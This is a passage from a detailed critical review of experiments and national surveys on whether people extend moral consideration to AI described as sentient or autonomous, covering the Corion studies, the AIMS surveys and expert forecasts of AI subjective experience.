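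The effect of treatment on perceived mind looks too small to explain by itself a correlation of .58. Stabbing George, a fictional robot, raised his perceived pain by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. But that was the effect of one short story, and people's attitudes to the machines they live with have much longer to develop.

Statistical controls like Pauketat and Anthis's can reduce the influence of a general fondness for AI, but they can't show whether belief in AI sentience or moral concern came first. To test that, researchers have to vary the belief themselves, for example by telling randomly chosen participants that an AI is sentient and the rest that it is not.

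## Experiments that describe an AI as sentient or autonomous

Pauketat and colleagues varied people's beliefs in this way in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. They varied beliefs about sentience and about autonomy, which is the capacity to set one's own goals and act independently of others. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, and nobody took part in more than one. The paper appeared in April 2026 in the proceedings of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

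### What people understand by the two words

The researchers first ran three pilot studies with 374 participants to find out what ordinary people mean by sentience and autonomy. In the first, 124 people defined both terms in their own words. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness.

In the second pilot, 100 people ranked the capacities they associated with "autonomy" and "sentience". Their idea of autonomy was narrow and close to the scholarly one: free will, independence from others, self-control and the ability to change one's goals. Their idea of sentience was looser, centred on emotions, pain and pleasure but also including self-awareness, human-like intelligence, life and free will.

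People who hear that an AI is sentient may assume it also makes its own choices. An experiment that mentions only sentience would then change their beliefs about autonomy too, making it hard to tell which belief had changed their answers to the moral questions. The third pilot, with 150 people, tested descriptions that the researchers had written to separate sentience from autonomy.

### An assistant called Corion

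The descriptions are of Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and searches for and summarises information. Participants read seven statements about Corion and a short example. The statements came in matched pairs, so that one group read that Corion had a capacity and the other read that Corion lacked it:

| Capacity | Corion has it | Corion lacks it |
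|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can turn itself on at any time; acts completely independently of others | Can never turn itself on; does not act independently of others |
| Sentience | Has unlimited sensing capacities; feels a wide range of moods and emotions | Has no sensing capacities; has no moods or emotions |

In every example, a breeze cools the room. The autonomous Corion turns itself on, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stays off until somebody needs a calculation. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and is content for a long time afterwards, and the non-sentient one feels nothing.

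In the first two experiments, all participants then read about Corion's day at work. The morning went well, but in the afternoon Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. Participants rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind from 0 to 100 before answering the moral-treatment and scope-of-justice scales, along with questions about threat and policy.

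Some of these details could affect the moral answers. The overtime story is about unfair treatment, and participants read it shortly before a statement about fairness. It could make people sympathise even with a Corion that feels nothing, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The order of the questions could widen it, because participants who have just rated whether Corion feels pain may think the researchers expect their moral answers to be consistent with that rating.

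The sentience text also describes more than the capacity for good and bad experiences. "Unlimited sensing capacities" are a form of perception, and a machine could have excellent sensors without feeling anything. The example doesn't mention suffering either; the sentient Corion only enjoys a breeze. A text about an assistant that could be in agony might have produced stronger moral reactions.

### One description at a time

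Experiment 1 (254 participants) varied only autonomy, and Experiment 2 (256 participants) varied only sentience. The table gives the differences on the two moral scales. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the descriptions had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below .05.

| Description | Scale | Difference in points | *d* | *p* |
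|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous v. not (Experiment 1) | Moral treatment | 0.6 | 0.44 | < .001 |
| | Scope of justice | 0.5 | 0.33 | .008 |
| Sentient v. not (Experiment 2) | Moral treatment | 0.3 | 0.24 | .054 |
| | Scope of justice | 0.4 | 0.26 | .036 |

All four differences are in the same direction, but one of the two for sentience narrowly misses statistical significance. Pauketat and colleagues report this in their results, but in their summary of the hypotheses they list the prediction that sentience increases moral consideration as supported in Experiment 2. The label "partial", which they use for other predictions in the same summary, would have been more accurate.

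The evidence in Experiment 2 is also weaker than "supported" suggests, because testing one hypothesis on two scales gives two chances to find an effect by luck. The simplest correction for this requires a *p*-value below .025, and neither scale has a *p*-value that low.

This experiment also doesn't show that sentience affects one scale and not the other. The two effects, 0.24 and 0.26, are almost identical but fall on opposite sides of the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect medium effects. With groups of this size, an effect of about 0.25 has only about an even chance of reaching significance, so one significant result and one near miss is roughly what a real effect of that size would produce. The two later experiments had many more participants, and in both, sentience significantly raised both scores.

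Neither experiment is a clean test of one capacity, because each description also changed beliefs about the other. The autonomy text raised Corion's perceived sentience by about 30 points out of 100, and the sentience text raised its perceived autonomy by about 37. Participants who read that Corion decided to study the wind may have thought that it was curious, and curiosity seems like a feeling. This overlap makes it hard to conclude that autonomy matters more than sentience, as the two experiments taken alone would suggest.

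### A 63-point change and a 0.4-point change

The sentience text strongly affected how sentient participants said Corion was. Their average rating was 6.45 when they had read that it was not sentient and 69.37 when they had read that it was, a difference of 63 points, or nearly two-thirds of the scale. The difference in scope of justice was much smaller, at 0.4 points, or about 7% of that scale's six-point range.

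People who read that Corion was sentient scored 2.91 standard deviations higher than the other group on perceived sentience, but only 0.26 higher on scope of justice. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group would rate Corion as more sentient than a randomly chosen person from the other group would about 98% of the time, but would have the higher scope-of-justice score only about 57% of the time.

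Participants rated the sentience of Corion, but the moral scales are about "robots/AIs" in general. A participant could believe that Corion feels pleasure and that it would be cruel to overwork it, but that almost no other AI feels anything. She would then have no reason to change her answer about whether fairness applies to robots and AIs. This mismatch is the main reason to doubt the conclusion that people care little whether an AI can feel.

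On this strict reading, a difference of 0.4 points is larger than the description justifies, because people revised their view of a whole category after reading about one imaginary member. People do sometimes generalise like this. In Manoli and colleagues' experiment, a story about one malicious chatbot lowered the moral-treatment ratings of chatbots in general by a similar amount.

Other participants may have read "robots/AIs" as meaning machines like Corion. For them, the question matches the description, so a small change in their answers would show that believing an AI is sentient makes only a small moral difference. The average of 0.4 points could come from many people revising their views a little, or from a few who answered about Corion and changed their answers a lot.

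It is also unclear which other AIs participants had in mind, and AIs vary widely. In the survey of 26 entities by researchers at the Sentience Institute, people held some AIs more morally responsible for harm than others, and they rated the highest, a self-driving Tesla, about level with a chimpanzee. A participant who pictures a robot vacuum cleaner when she answers the moral questions has little reason to draw on what she has learned about Corion.

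The mismatch probably isn't the whole explanation. In Wieringa and colleagues' experiments on George, the description and the moral question concerned the same robot, yet the description still changed perceived pain much more clearly than moral judgements. This evidence is weak, because participants may have been judging Dr Richardson more than the harm to George.

The sentience ratings may also overstate how much participants' beliefs changed. Participants rated what Corion can feel just after reading that it has moods and emotions, so a high rating shows only that they had read the text and accepted it for the purposes of the story. They may still have thought such an assistant impossible, which would give them less reason to rethink what real AIs are owed.

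The researchers also did not ask whether the text had changed participants' beliefs about AI in general, which is the most useful missing measurement. If the correlation of .58 between mind attributed to future AIs and scope of justice were entirely causal, which is a generous assumption, a rise of 0.26 standard deviations in scope of justice would require a rise of about 0.45 standard deviations in beliefs about AI minds in general. Reading one story could plausibly produce that. The small moral effect would then be compatible with people caring a good deal about whether an AI can feel.

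Researchers could separate these explanations with small changes to the design. They could give participants the same moral statements twice, once about Corion and once about robots and AIs in general. If the difference were two points for Corion and 0.4 for AI in general, the mismatch would explain most of the contrast. Researchers could also tell some participants that Corion is unique and others that every AI assistant now works like Corion.

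### Both descriptions together

In Experiments 3 and 4, Pauketat and colleagues varied autonomy and sentience at the same time, so participants read that Corion was autonomous only, sentient only, both or neither. Every description now addressed both capacities explicitly, which left participants less room to infer one from the other. Experiment 3 had 741 participants. Experiment 4 had 1,451, to make it easier to detect how the two capacities combine, and it left out the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" in case those words carried associations of their own.

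The separation worked fairly well. In both experiments, the sentience text raised perceived autonomy by only 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, down from 1.64, and the autonomy text raised perceived sentience by only about 0.25, down from 1.30.

The next table gives the effect of each capacity on the moral scales, averaged over what participants read about the other capacity. The values of *d* are converted from the test statistics in the paper.

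| Capacity | Experiment | Moral treatment | Scope of justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 0.22 (*p* = .002) | 0.14 (*p* = .060) |
| | 4 | 0.24 (*p* < .001) | 0.18 (*p* < .001) |
| Sentience | 3 | 0.41 (*p* < .001) | 0.26 (*p* < .001) |
| | 4 | 0.28 (*p* < .001) | 0.24 (*p* < .001) |

Autonomy's effect on scope of justice was not significant in Experiment 3, yet the researchers again list the corresponding hypothesis as fully supported.

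These averages hide the most interesting result, which is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one capacity depends on whether the other is present. It was significant for scope of justice in both experiments (*p* = .031 and .001) and for moral treatment in Experiment 4 (*p* = .003) but not in Experiment 3 (*p* = .100). Combining the interactions with the average effects shows roughly how far each group scored above the group that read that Corion had neither capacity, in standard deviations:

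| Scale | Experiment | Autonomous only | Sentient only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral treatment | 3 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| | 4 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Scope of justice | 3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | 4 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

If the effects were additive, the last row would show about 0.76 for an AI with both capacities. It shows 0.42, hardly more than for sentience alone. Pauketat and colleagues predicted that the Corion with both capacities would receive the most moral consideration, but Experiment 4 did not support this. They also predicted that the Corion with neither would receive the least, and it did on both scales in both experiments.

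The result depends heavily on the "neither" group, so it matters how many people were excluded from it. The paper gives the number who failed an attention check in this group in Experiment 4 as 114, which must be an error for 14. The researchers recruited 1,530 people and analysed 1,451, a loss of 79. A technical fault accounts for 13 of these and failed checks in the other three groups for 52, which leaves 14. Excluding 14 people is not a concern, but excluding 114 would have removed nearly a quarter of the group, compared with 2% to 6% of each of the others, and the people who remained might have differed from everyone else in more than what they had read.

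### Why a second capacity adds so little

Perhaps many people need only one reason to extend moral consideration to AI. Someone might think it is wrong to override an AI that has its own goals, and equally wrong to hurt an AI that can feel. Once she accepts that AIs deserve respect for one of these reasons, learning that the other also applies doesn't change her conclusion. This fits philosophical views on which either autonomy or welfare is enough to make an entity a moral patient.

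Another possible explanation is that participants who read about autonomy also assumed sentience, so the "autonomous only" group was judging an AI with both. Pauketat and colleagues favour a version of this, saying that autonomy consistently increased perceived sentience and that this perception explained the moral responses, citing exploratory analyses of Experiment 4.

The figures from Experiment 4 suggest that perceived sentience explains only a small part of autonomy's effect on moral consideration. The sentience text raised perceived sentience by about 2.5 standard deviations and, when Corion was described as not autonomous, raised scope of justice by 0.41. The autonomy text raised perceived sentience by only 0.24, about a tenth as much. If autonomy affected moral consideration only through perceived sentience, and the effect was proportional, the autonomy text should have raised scope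 of justice by about 0.04. It raised it by 0.35 when Corion was described as not sentient. The estimate of 0.04 would be too low if a first slight suspicion that an AI can feel mattered far more than later increases. This is possible, since people may become cautious as soon as they think an AI might have feelings. Otherwise, people seem to give autonomy some moral weight of its own.

A third possible explanation is that denying both capacities lowers scores, and that neither capacity does much to raise them. The "neither" Corion can never turn itself on, senses nothing, feels nothing and does nothing of its own accord. Participants may have pictured a calculator and answered the questions about robots and AIs with calculators in mind. Pauketat and colleagues give calculators and smart televisions as examples of machines with neither capacity.

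The experiments can't rule out that denying Corion's capacities lowered moral consideration, because none of them included a group that read only about Corion's job. If such a group scored as low as the "neither" group, the capacities would be raising moral consideration, whereas if it scored as high as the other three, the denials would be lowering it. Experiments 1 and 2 also lacked such a group, so their differences of 0.4 or 0.5 points might come from the positive text, the negative text or both.

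Participants may also have found it hard to imagine a Corion that is sentient but not autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that people can more easily picture machines that are autonomous without being sentient, such as a Roomba, or fictional characters that are both, such as Data in *Star Trek*. Participants who couldn't imagine an assistant that feels joy but never acts on its own may have assumed it had some autonomy, which would make the "sentient only" and "both" groups more alike than intended. This can't explain the whole pattern, though, because participants saw clearly more mind in the Corion with both capacities than in the one that was only sentient, yet gave it little or no more moral consideration.

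### Does sentience matter more than autonomy?

Pauketat and colleagues say in the abstract, and repeated when announcing the paper, that sentience increased moral consideration more than autonomy did. Across all four experiments, they report an average effect of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy, a statistically significant difference. These averages mostly reflect things other than moral consideration, so they are not good evidence for the claim in the abstract.

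The pooled analysis combines 42 effects, six for each of seven outcomes. Only two of the outcomes are moral, while three concern Corion's mind (perceived autonomy, perceived sentience and mind perception in general) and two concern threat and policy. The effects on perceived mind are many times larger than the rest, so they largely determine the averages. No moral effect in any of the experiments is close to 0.70 or 0.90.

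The researchers repeated the analysis without perceived autonomy and perceived sentience, and sentience still had a larger effect than autonomy. However, that analysis included mind perception, and half of the items on the mind-perception scale are about emotions. The sentience text states whether Corion has emotions, so on those items participants were largely repeating what they had read. The sentience text had an effect of between 2.0 and 2.5 on this scale in each experiment that used it. The autonomy text had an effect of about 1.5 in Experiment 1 and 0.7 to 0.8 in the other two. This scale accounts for most of the pooled difference between sentience and autonomy.

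The gap between sentience and autonomy is much smaller for the moral outcomes alone. Averages that give larger experiments more weight are about 0.31 for sentience and 0.26 for autonomy on moral treatment, and about 0.25 for sentience and 0.18 for autonomy on scope of justice.

Experiments 3 and 4 allow a fairer comparison because they randomly assigned people from the same pool to the "sentient only" and "autonomous only" groups. Across the two experiments, the sentient Corion scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher than the autonomous one on each moral scale, or roughly an eighth of a point. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.03 to 0.2. The true difference could therefore be zero, or it could be large relative to the effects being compared, since autonomy's average effect on scope of justice in these experiments was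 only 0.16.

The moral claim in the abstract may well be correct, but the experiments don't establish it. Researchers would need nearly 2,000 people in each of the two groups to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.09, and these experiments combined had about 540 in each.

Any such comparison also depends on whether the two texts were equally strong. By one measure they were, since each raised ratings of the capacity it described by 63 points out of 100. But autonomy and sentience have no common unit, and a different pair of texts could produce a different ranking. Participants might sympathize less with a Corion that refused orders and much more with one that begged for rest. All 2,702 participants read about the same assistant, so even a very precise result would apply only to these descriptions of Corion.

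### Effects on perceived threat

The researchers also asked whether AIs may be harmful, for example to future generations, and whether participants would support bans on advanced AI. Reading that Corion was autonomous made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that tested it. The effect was small and shrank from 0.28 in Experiment 1 to 0.11 in Experiment 4. Reading this did not significantly increase support for bans in any of the three experiments.

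Describing the AI as sentient had inconsistent effects. In Experiment 2 it increased both perceived harm (*d* = 0.32) and support for bans (*d* = 0.30). In Experiment 3 it had no effect on perceived harm and slightly reduced support for bans, and in Experiment 4 it affected neither. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that participants in Experiment 2 assumed a sentient Corion was also autonomous and found the autonomy threatening, and that sentience stopped seeming threatening once the later texts described autonomy separately. This explanation fits the large rise in perceived autonomy in Experiment 2. It remains uncertain because ChatGPT appeared before Experiment 3, and the researchers acknowledge that the change in news coverage may have affected the answers.

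In Experiments 1 and 4, reading about an autonomous Corion significantly increased perceived harm and the scores on both moral scales. People can evidently become warier of AI and more inclined to think it deserves fair treatment at the same time. This suggests that they don't answer all these scales from one general liking or dislike of AI. If they did, a text that made AI seem more harmful should also have made them less willing to grant it moral consideration.

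## What national surveys find about present and sentient AI

Participants in the Corion experiments read several sentences about what the assistant could feel. A pollster can introduce the same idea with one word, by asking about "sentient AI" instead of "AI". If a headline then omits "sentient", it misreports an opinion about imagined machines as an opinion about ChatGPT.

### Present, future and conditional questions

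Present questions are about AI as it is now, such as whether any existing AI is sentient. Future questions are about what AI will or could become. Conditional questions are about how people should treat an AI if it is sentient, so respondents can answer them without believing that any AI ever will be.

De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022), in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, asked 439 people online how convincing it would be to grant robots rights when "they can experience pain". They also asked, without any condition, whether robots should have various rights, such as a right not to suffer abuse. Someone who is sure that no robot will ever feel pain could consistently call pain a very convincing reason to grant rights and still answer no to the unconditional question. De Graaf and colleagues found that attitudes to robot rights depended on the capacities people thought robots had or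 would have. Someone who opposes robot rights when asked unconditionally may therefore be expressing a view about what robots are like, about what people owe to beings that feel, or both.

Survey questions about present AI can also mislead by grouping AI with other things. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,000 Americans agreed in May 2026 that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots)" experience feelings. Anyone who thinks dogs have feelings has a reason to agree, so the 68% is almost no evidence of what people believe about robots.

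Two American surveys asked only about AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the late-2024 wave of the AIMS survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of the public and AI researchers. The table shows US adults' answers, including those to one conditional question from the first AIMS wave.

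| Kind | Question | Date | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Are any existing robots or AIs sentient? | Nov–Dec 2024 | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure | Pauketat and colleagues |
| Future | Could robots or AIs ever be sentient? | Nov–Dec 2024 | 35% yes, 25% no, 40% not sure | Pauketat and colleagues |
| Present | How likely is it that AI has subjective experience now? | May 2024 | Median of 5% | Dreksler and colleagues |
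| Future | How likely is it by 2100? | May 2024 | Median of 60% | Dreksler and colleagues |
| Conditional | Do sentient robots and AIs deserve respect? | Nov–Dec 2021 | 75% of those with an opinion agree | Pauketat and colleagues |

In 2024, twice as many people thought sentient AI was possible as thought it already existed, and only a quarter ruled it out. The conditional question drew by far the most agreement, although it is about beings that few respondents thought existed. Because that question was asked in an earlier year and measures something else, the closest comparison is still Pauketat and Anthis's, in which the same people valued the feelings of future AIs more than those of current ones.

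Survey questions about future AI are hard to interpret when they give no date. On 30 April 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 3,516 American adults how likely it was that some AI systems would "eventually develop consciousness". No more than 28% chose any one answer. Because "eventually" sets no date, two people who gave the same answer might have been thinking of times as far apart as 2030 and the year 3000.

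### The AIMS survey since 2021

For the first wave of AIMS, in November and December 2021, the polling company Ipsos recruited 1,232 adults to match the US population on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The Sentience Institute repeated the survey in 2023 and 2024, and Pauketat (2026) says in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the institute ran another wave in 2025.

Although respondents in 2021 opposed torturing sentient AIs, only 48% of those with an opinion agreed that such AIs deserve a place in the moral circle. Support was higher for safeguards in scientific research than for a rule against re-programming sentient AIs without their consent.

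The published percentages exclude respondents who chose "No opinion". On average, 17% chose it for statements about the treatment of AIs, compared with 4% for similar statements about animals and 5% for those about the environment. If 17% also chose it for the statement about respect, the published 75% agreement amounts to about 62% of all respondents. By the same calculation, about 40% of all respondents agreed that sentient AIs belong in the moral circle.

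In 2024, Americans leaned towards banning sentient AI and two related technologies but were close to neutral, on average, about protecting AIs, even when the questions supposed that the AIs were sentient. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 1,099 respondents whom Ipsos recruited averaged 4.82 on statements supporting the bans and 4.72 on statements that AI may be harmful. They averaged 3.98 on the six statements about treatment and 3.81 on statements about legal rights, welfare standards, campaigning and other forms of protection. AIMS counts "No opinion" as a 4, which pulls all these averages towards neutral.

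Pauketat reports that people attributed significantly more mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021 and showed significantly more moral concern for it. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two survey waves is an obvious possible cause. But the mind measure averages two questions about feeling with two about thinking, so it could have risen because ChatGPT made AI seem more intelligent, even if nobody concluded that AI has feelings.

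For the measure of moral concern, respondents say how much concern people should show for eleven kinds of AI, such as factory robots, personal assistants and exact digital copies of human brains. One of the eleven is "complex language algorithms". The wording stayed the same from 2021 to 2023, but respondents may have understood it differently, because many would have had no example in mind in 2021 and by 2023 they could think of ChatGPT.

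This problem has probably grown since. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, in which 29% said chatbots were the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, and only 8% named robots or science fiction. AIMS asks about "robots/AIs", which puts robots first. Someone who pictures a humanoid robot when answering AIMS may be giving an opinion about a machine she otherwise rarely thinks about.

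Among people with an opinion, support for a global ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. With samples of this size, a four-point change could easily be due to chance, but the full eight-point rise is less likely to be.

Pauketat and colleagues also put the 2024 questions to 1,510 people from Prolific. Of these, 57% supported the ban and 11% thought that sentient AIs already existed, compared with 66% and 17% in the Ipsos sample. The Prolific respondents had more experience with AI (64% had talked to a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample) and expressed less moral concern for it. Differences in experience and demographics did not explain most of the gaps, so researchers can't simply adjust Prolific results for these differences to estimate national opinion.

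### When people expect AI to have experiences

Dreksler and colleagues told respondents that a being has subjective experience if it perceives or feels things from its own point of view, so their term covers more than sentience. From 8 to 30 May 2024, they surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and a Prolific sample of 825 Americans that matched the US population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Only about 6% of the researchers who received an invitation took part, but the invitation didn't mention subjective experience, so people with strong views on machine minds had no special reason to reply.

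These are the median estimates of the chance that AI has subjective experience by each date, and of the chance that it never will:

| Group | 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| US public | 5% | 30% | 60% | 25% |

The two groups look similar, but people within each disagreed widely. A quarter of the public put the chance by 2100 at 24% or lower, and another quarter put it at 95% or higher.

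These estimates came from respondents who were given dates and asked for probabilities. Others were given probabilities and asked for dates, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups. Respondents who gave dates could not answer "never", so some questions were impossible to answer coherently. About half the public thought there was at least a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. That belief rules out a 90% chance by any year, yet the median year given for a 90% chance was 2075.

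AIMS has produced much shorter forecasts. In 2021, most people who thought sentient AI possible expected it within 20 years, and Pauketat and colleagues now summarise the public as expecting it, along with several other kinds of advanced AI, within two to five years. The 2021 survey calculated its median by counting people who thought sentient AI already existed as zero years and excluding those who thought it would never exist. Both choices lower the median. If later waves kept this method, "the public expects sentient AI within five years" is not a fair summary of all Americans' views.

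Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median was 67% for the public and 65% for researchers. *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* argues for a much lower threshold, a non-negligible chance. The public's median threshold is also higher than its median forecast for 2100, so a typical respondent who applied her own threshold might still give AI no consideration then. This comparison is rough because the forecast is about whether any AI will have experiences, while the threshold is about a particular AI, which might be more convincing.

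Some people may conclude sooner that AI has subjective experience because of what it can do. Most of the public, but not most of the researchers, thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, be a judge or write complex books. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 10% of American adults were using chatbots for emotional support or advice in February 2026. Users who think an AI would need subjective experience to be as good as a therapist, and who find their chatbot that good, have a reason to conclude that it has subjective experience.

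### How much difference supposed experience makes

Dreksler and colleagues then asked respondents how an AI should be treated if they were confident it had subjective experience. On balance, both the public and researchers agreed that such AIs should receive respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give pets. Both groups were much less willing to grant them autonomy or civil and political rights, such as voting. Among the public, 49% supported rights to things like maintenance and energy, compared with 35% of researchers. Strong majorities of both groups thought that these AIs should answer for their actions and behave fairly.

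Both groups were divided on whether to protect the welfare of such AIs for their own sake, the question closest to moral consideration. Support for protecting these AIs was far lower than for animals or the environment, and closer to the level for businesses.

The survey can't show how much describing an AI as having subjective experience raises support for protecting it, because its questions about protection were all about a hypothetical AI with subjective experience, and nobody answered the same questions about ordinary AI. If almost nobody would protect an ordinary AI, even a level of support far below that for animals could be a large increase. The Corion experiments did have comparison groups and are better evidence that the increase is small, although their moral questions were about AI in general.

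Even when asked to suppose that AIs had subjective experience, the survey's respondents did not give them the same moral consideration as animals. One reason may be the survey's broad definition of subjective experience, which would include an AI that sees colours but feels no pleasure or pain, and so would not need protection from suffering. That can't be the whole explanation, because AIMS defined sentience in terms of happiness and suffering, and its respondents in 2021 were still less willing to include sentient AIs in the moral circle than animals.

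Respondents were also less willing to include sentient AIs than the environment, although few people think that forests and rivers feel anything. Apparently, people don't rank these entities mainly by how much they can feel. They may care more about what is familiar, alive or important to human life. Or they may doubt that AI could be sentient, even when asked to suppose it is, and so take an endangered forest more seriously.

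### Opposing both cruelty and creation

In the 2021 AIMS survey, 75% of people with an opinion thought that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 58% wanted to ban their development. If the same people had opinions on both questions, at least 33% of them held both views, because the percentages add up to 133. The share could be as high as 58%.

Public support for preventing AI with subjective experience depends on how the question is asked. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban such AI and 41% disagreed, but 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build it and 31% disagreed. Apparently some people want developers not to build it but don't want governments to ban it.

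The results differ from AIMS partly because Dreksler and colleagues included people who were neutral or didn't know in their percentages, while the AIMS percentages cover only those who took a side. With those people excluded, 43% of the public supported a government ban and 57% thought that developers should never build such AI. The second figure matches support for a ban among Prolific respondents to AIMS later that year. The AIMS statement doesn't mention governments, so some people may agree with it mainly to say that nobody should build sentient AI.

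Someone can consistently oppose both the mistreatment of sentient AIs and their creation, just as someone can object to kicking a pug and also think breeders should stop producing dogs that struggle to breathe. On this protective interpretation, people support a ban because sentient AIs might suffer. The AIMS measure of support for bans was partly inspired by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called for a moratorium on research that might create artificial suffering.

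People may instead want a ban to protect themselves. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who saw AI as more threatening were more supportive of bans, while moral consideration for sentient AIs was unrelated to support for bans. Supporters of bans also tended to expect AI welfare to matter less as a social issue in the future. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of public respondents thought that AIs with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AIs without it, and 14% disagreed.

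This evidence favours fear over compassion, but not decisively. The AIMS measure averages support for bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. Compassion for machines gives people no obvious reason to ban enhanced humans, so the average may hide compassion's influence on support for banning sentient AI. People who care about sentient AIs may also disagree about a ban, with some wanting to prevent the AIs' suffering and others looking forward to their existence. These opposing views could cancel out, leaving no overall correlation.

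Other supporters of a ban may have no particular view about sentience. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that majorities of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and someone who thinks so might support a ban on almost any new kind of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A ban on sentient AI could seem like an easy way to slow development, since it would not take away anything most people think they use.

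A ban on sentient AI would also spare people new obligations. Most respondents to AIMS in 2021 thought that AIs should be subservient to humans, a view that would be much harder to defend if AIs could suffer. Someone who likes having a tireless assistant but would feel bad about overworking one that could suffer has a good reason to want assistants that feel nothing. That reason combines self-interest with moral concern, and researchers can't separate the two by asking only whether people support a ban.

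Pollsters could learn why people support a ban by asking whether they would still support it if sentient AIs were certain to be harmless to humans, and then if they were certain to be happy. People who fear AI should support the ban less if the AIs would be harmless, and people who want to prevent suffering should support it less if the AIs would be happy. People who simply don't want to owe anything to a machine would have little reason to change their minds in either case.

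## What survey answers leave open: samples, hypothetical cases and behaviour

Better questions could show more clearly why people want a ban on sentient AI, or why they think fairness does not apply to machines. But respondents would still be answering questions on a screen, and most of them are Americans whom researchers pay through online platforms.

### Who answers

The 2022 survey, the four Corion experiments and the conjoint experiment about which AIs it is worst to harm all recruited their participants through Prolific. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (Banks, 2021) also recruited 442 Americans there and asked them to describe how people might treat robots well or badly. Because these studies drew on the same pool of people, they confirm one another less than their number suggests. No one took part in more than one Corion experiment, but participants may well have answered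 other surveys about AI.

The samples also lean liberal, but this makes only a modest difference to the results. In the 2022 survey, the average was 2.96 on a scale from 1 ("very liberal") to 7 ("very conservative"). Each step towards the conservative end went with 0.16 points more exclusion of AIs, so a sample averaging 4 would have scored about 2.83 for inclusion instead of 3.00. Even at the far end of the confidence interval, the inclusion score would fall only to about 2.70.

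People recruited through Prolific have more experience with AI than other Americans but show less moral concern for it. Adjusting for experience does not close most of the gap. This fits the 2022 survey, in which people who encountered AI more often excluded it less from moral consideration. Something else about Prolific users probably accounts for much of the difference.

An unusual sample distorts an average directly, but it distorts the difference between two randomly assigned groups only if the text affects people missing from the sample differently. The Corion results are therefore less vulnerable than the survey averages, though they could still be distorted. Suppose that reading about a sentient AI raises scores by 0.6 points among people who have talked to a robot or AI, and by 0.1 among everyone else. In the 2024 comparison, 64% of the Prolific sample had talked to one, but only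 29% of the national sample had. An experiment on Prolific would then find an effect of about 0.42 points, when the national effect was about 0.25.

### Who asks

Most of the AI results on the two short scales come from researchers at the Sentience Institute. Pauketat writes that the institute treats expanding the moral circle as a key strategy for reducing "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Even honest researchers can let such an aim influence which questions they ask and how they label the answers.

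An organisation that wants to widen the moral circle could use high scores to argue that the public is ready to include AIs, or low scores to argue that there is more work to do. The low scores therefore don't show that the researchers are neutral.

Preregistration and open data make it easier to check whether researchers reported their results selectively. Pauketat and Anthis recorded their hypotheses in advance and reported that threat and social hierarchy failed to predict exclusion. They also set their criteria for dropping unreliable statements beforehand, so they could not simply keep the statements that gave the results they wanted. In the Corion experiments, Pauketat and colleagues disclosed that their planned analysis had failed a statistical check, moved it to the supplement and showed that it gave similar results. Anyone can download the data and code and redo the analysis.

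Researchers can still claim more than their results show. For example, the summary of the Corion hypotheses counts some near misses as successes. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that people are biased against seeing minds in present-day AIs and might have to be trained out of it, but their survey measured how much mind people attribute to AIs, not how much AIs have. The same paper describes present AIs as having limited sentience, if any. If so, respondents who saw little feeling in the AIs of 2021 were right and would not need training to change their view.

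The institute's aim is therefore more a reason to be wary of its summaries than of its numbers. Teams without this affiliation have also found broadly similar results, with people attributing little feeling to machines and showing only modest support for protecting them. A stricter safeguard would be a joint study with researchers who think concern for AI is a mistake, in which both sides agree on the wording and on what each result would mean before collecting data.

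### Taking a story at its word

Participants who rated Corion as highly sentient may have been reporting what the text told them, just as someone who says that Pinocchio's nose grows when he lies is reporting the story rather than a belief about wood. Participants could answer the moral questions in the same way, by working out what a decent person in the story would think and giving that as their answer.

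Pauketat and colleagues call their method "science fiction science". They argue that studying real interactions would not remove the need for hypothetical cases, because experts agree that no sentient AI exists. Researchers who want to know in advance how people would respond to one therefore have to describe it. Pauketat and colleagues add that people already react to the idea of sentient AI, and that there is little evidence about why.

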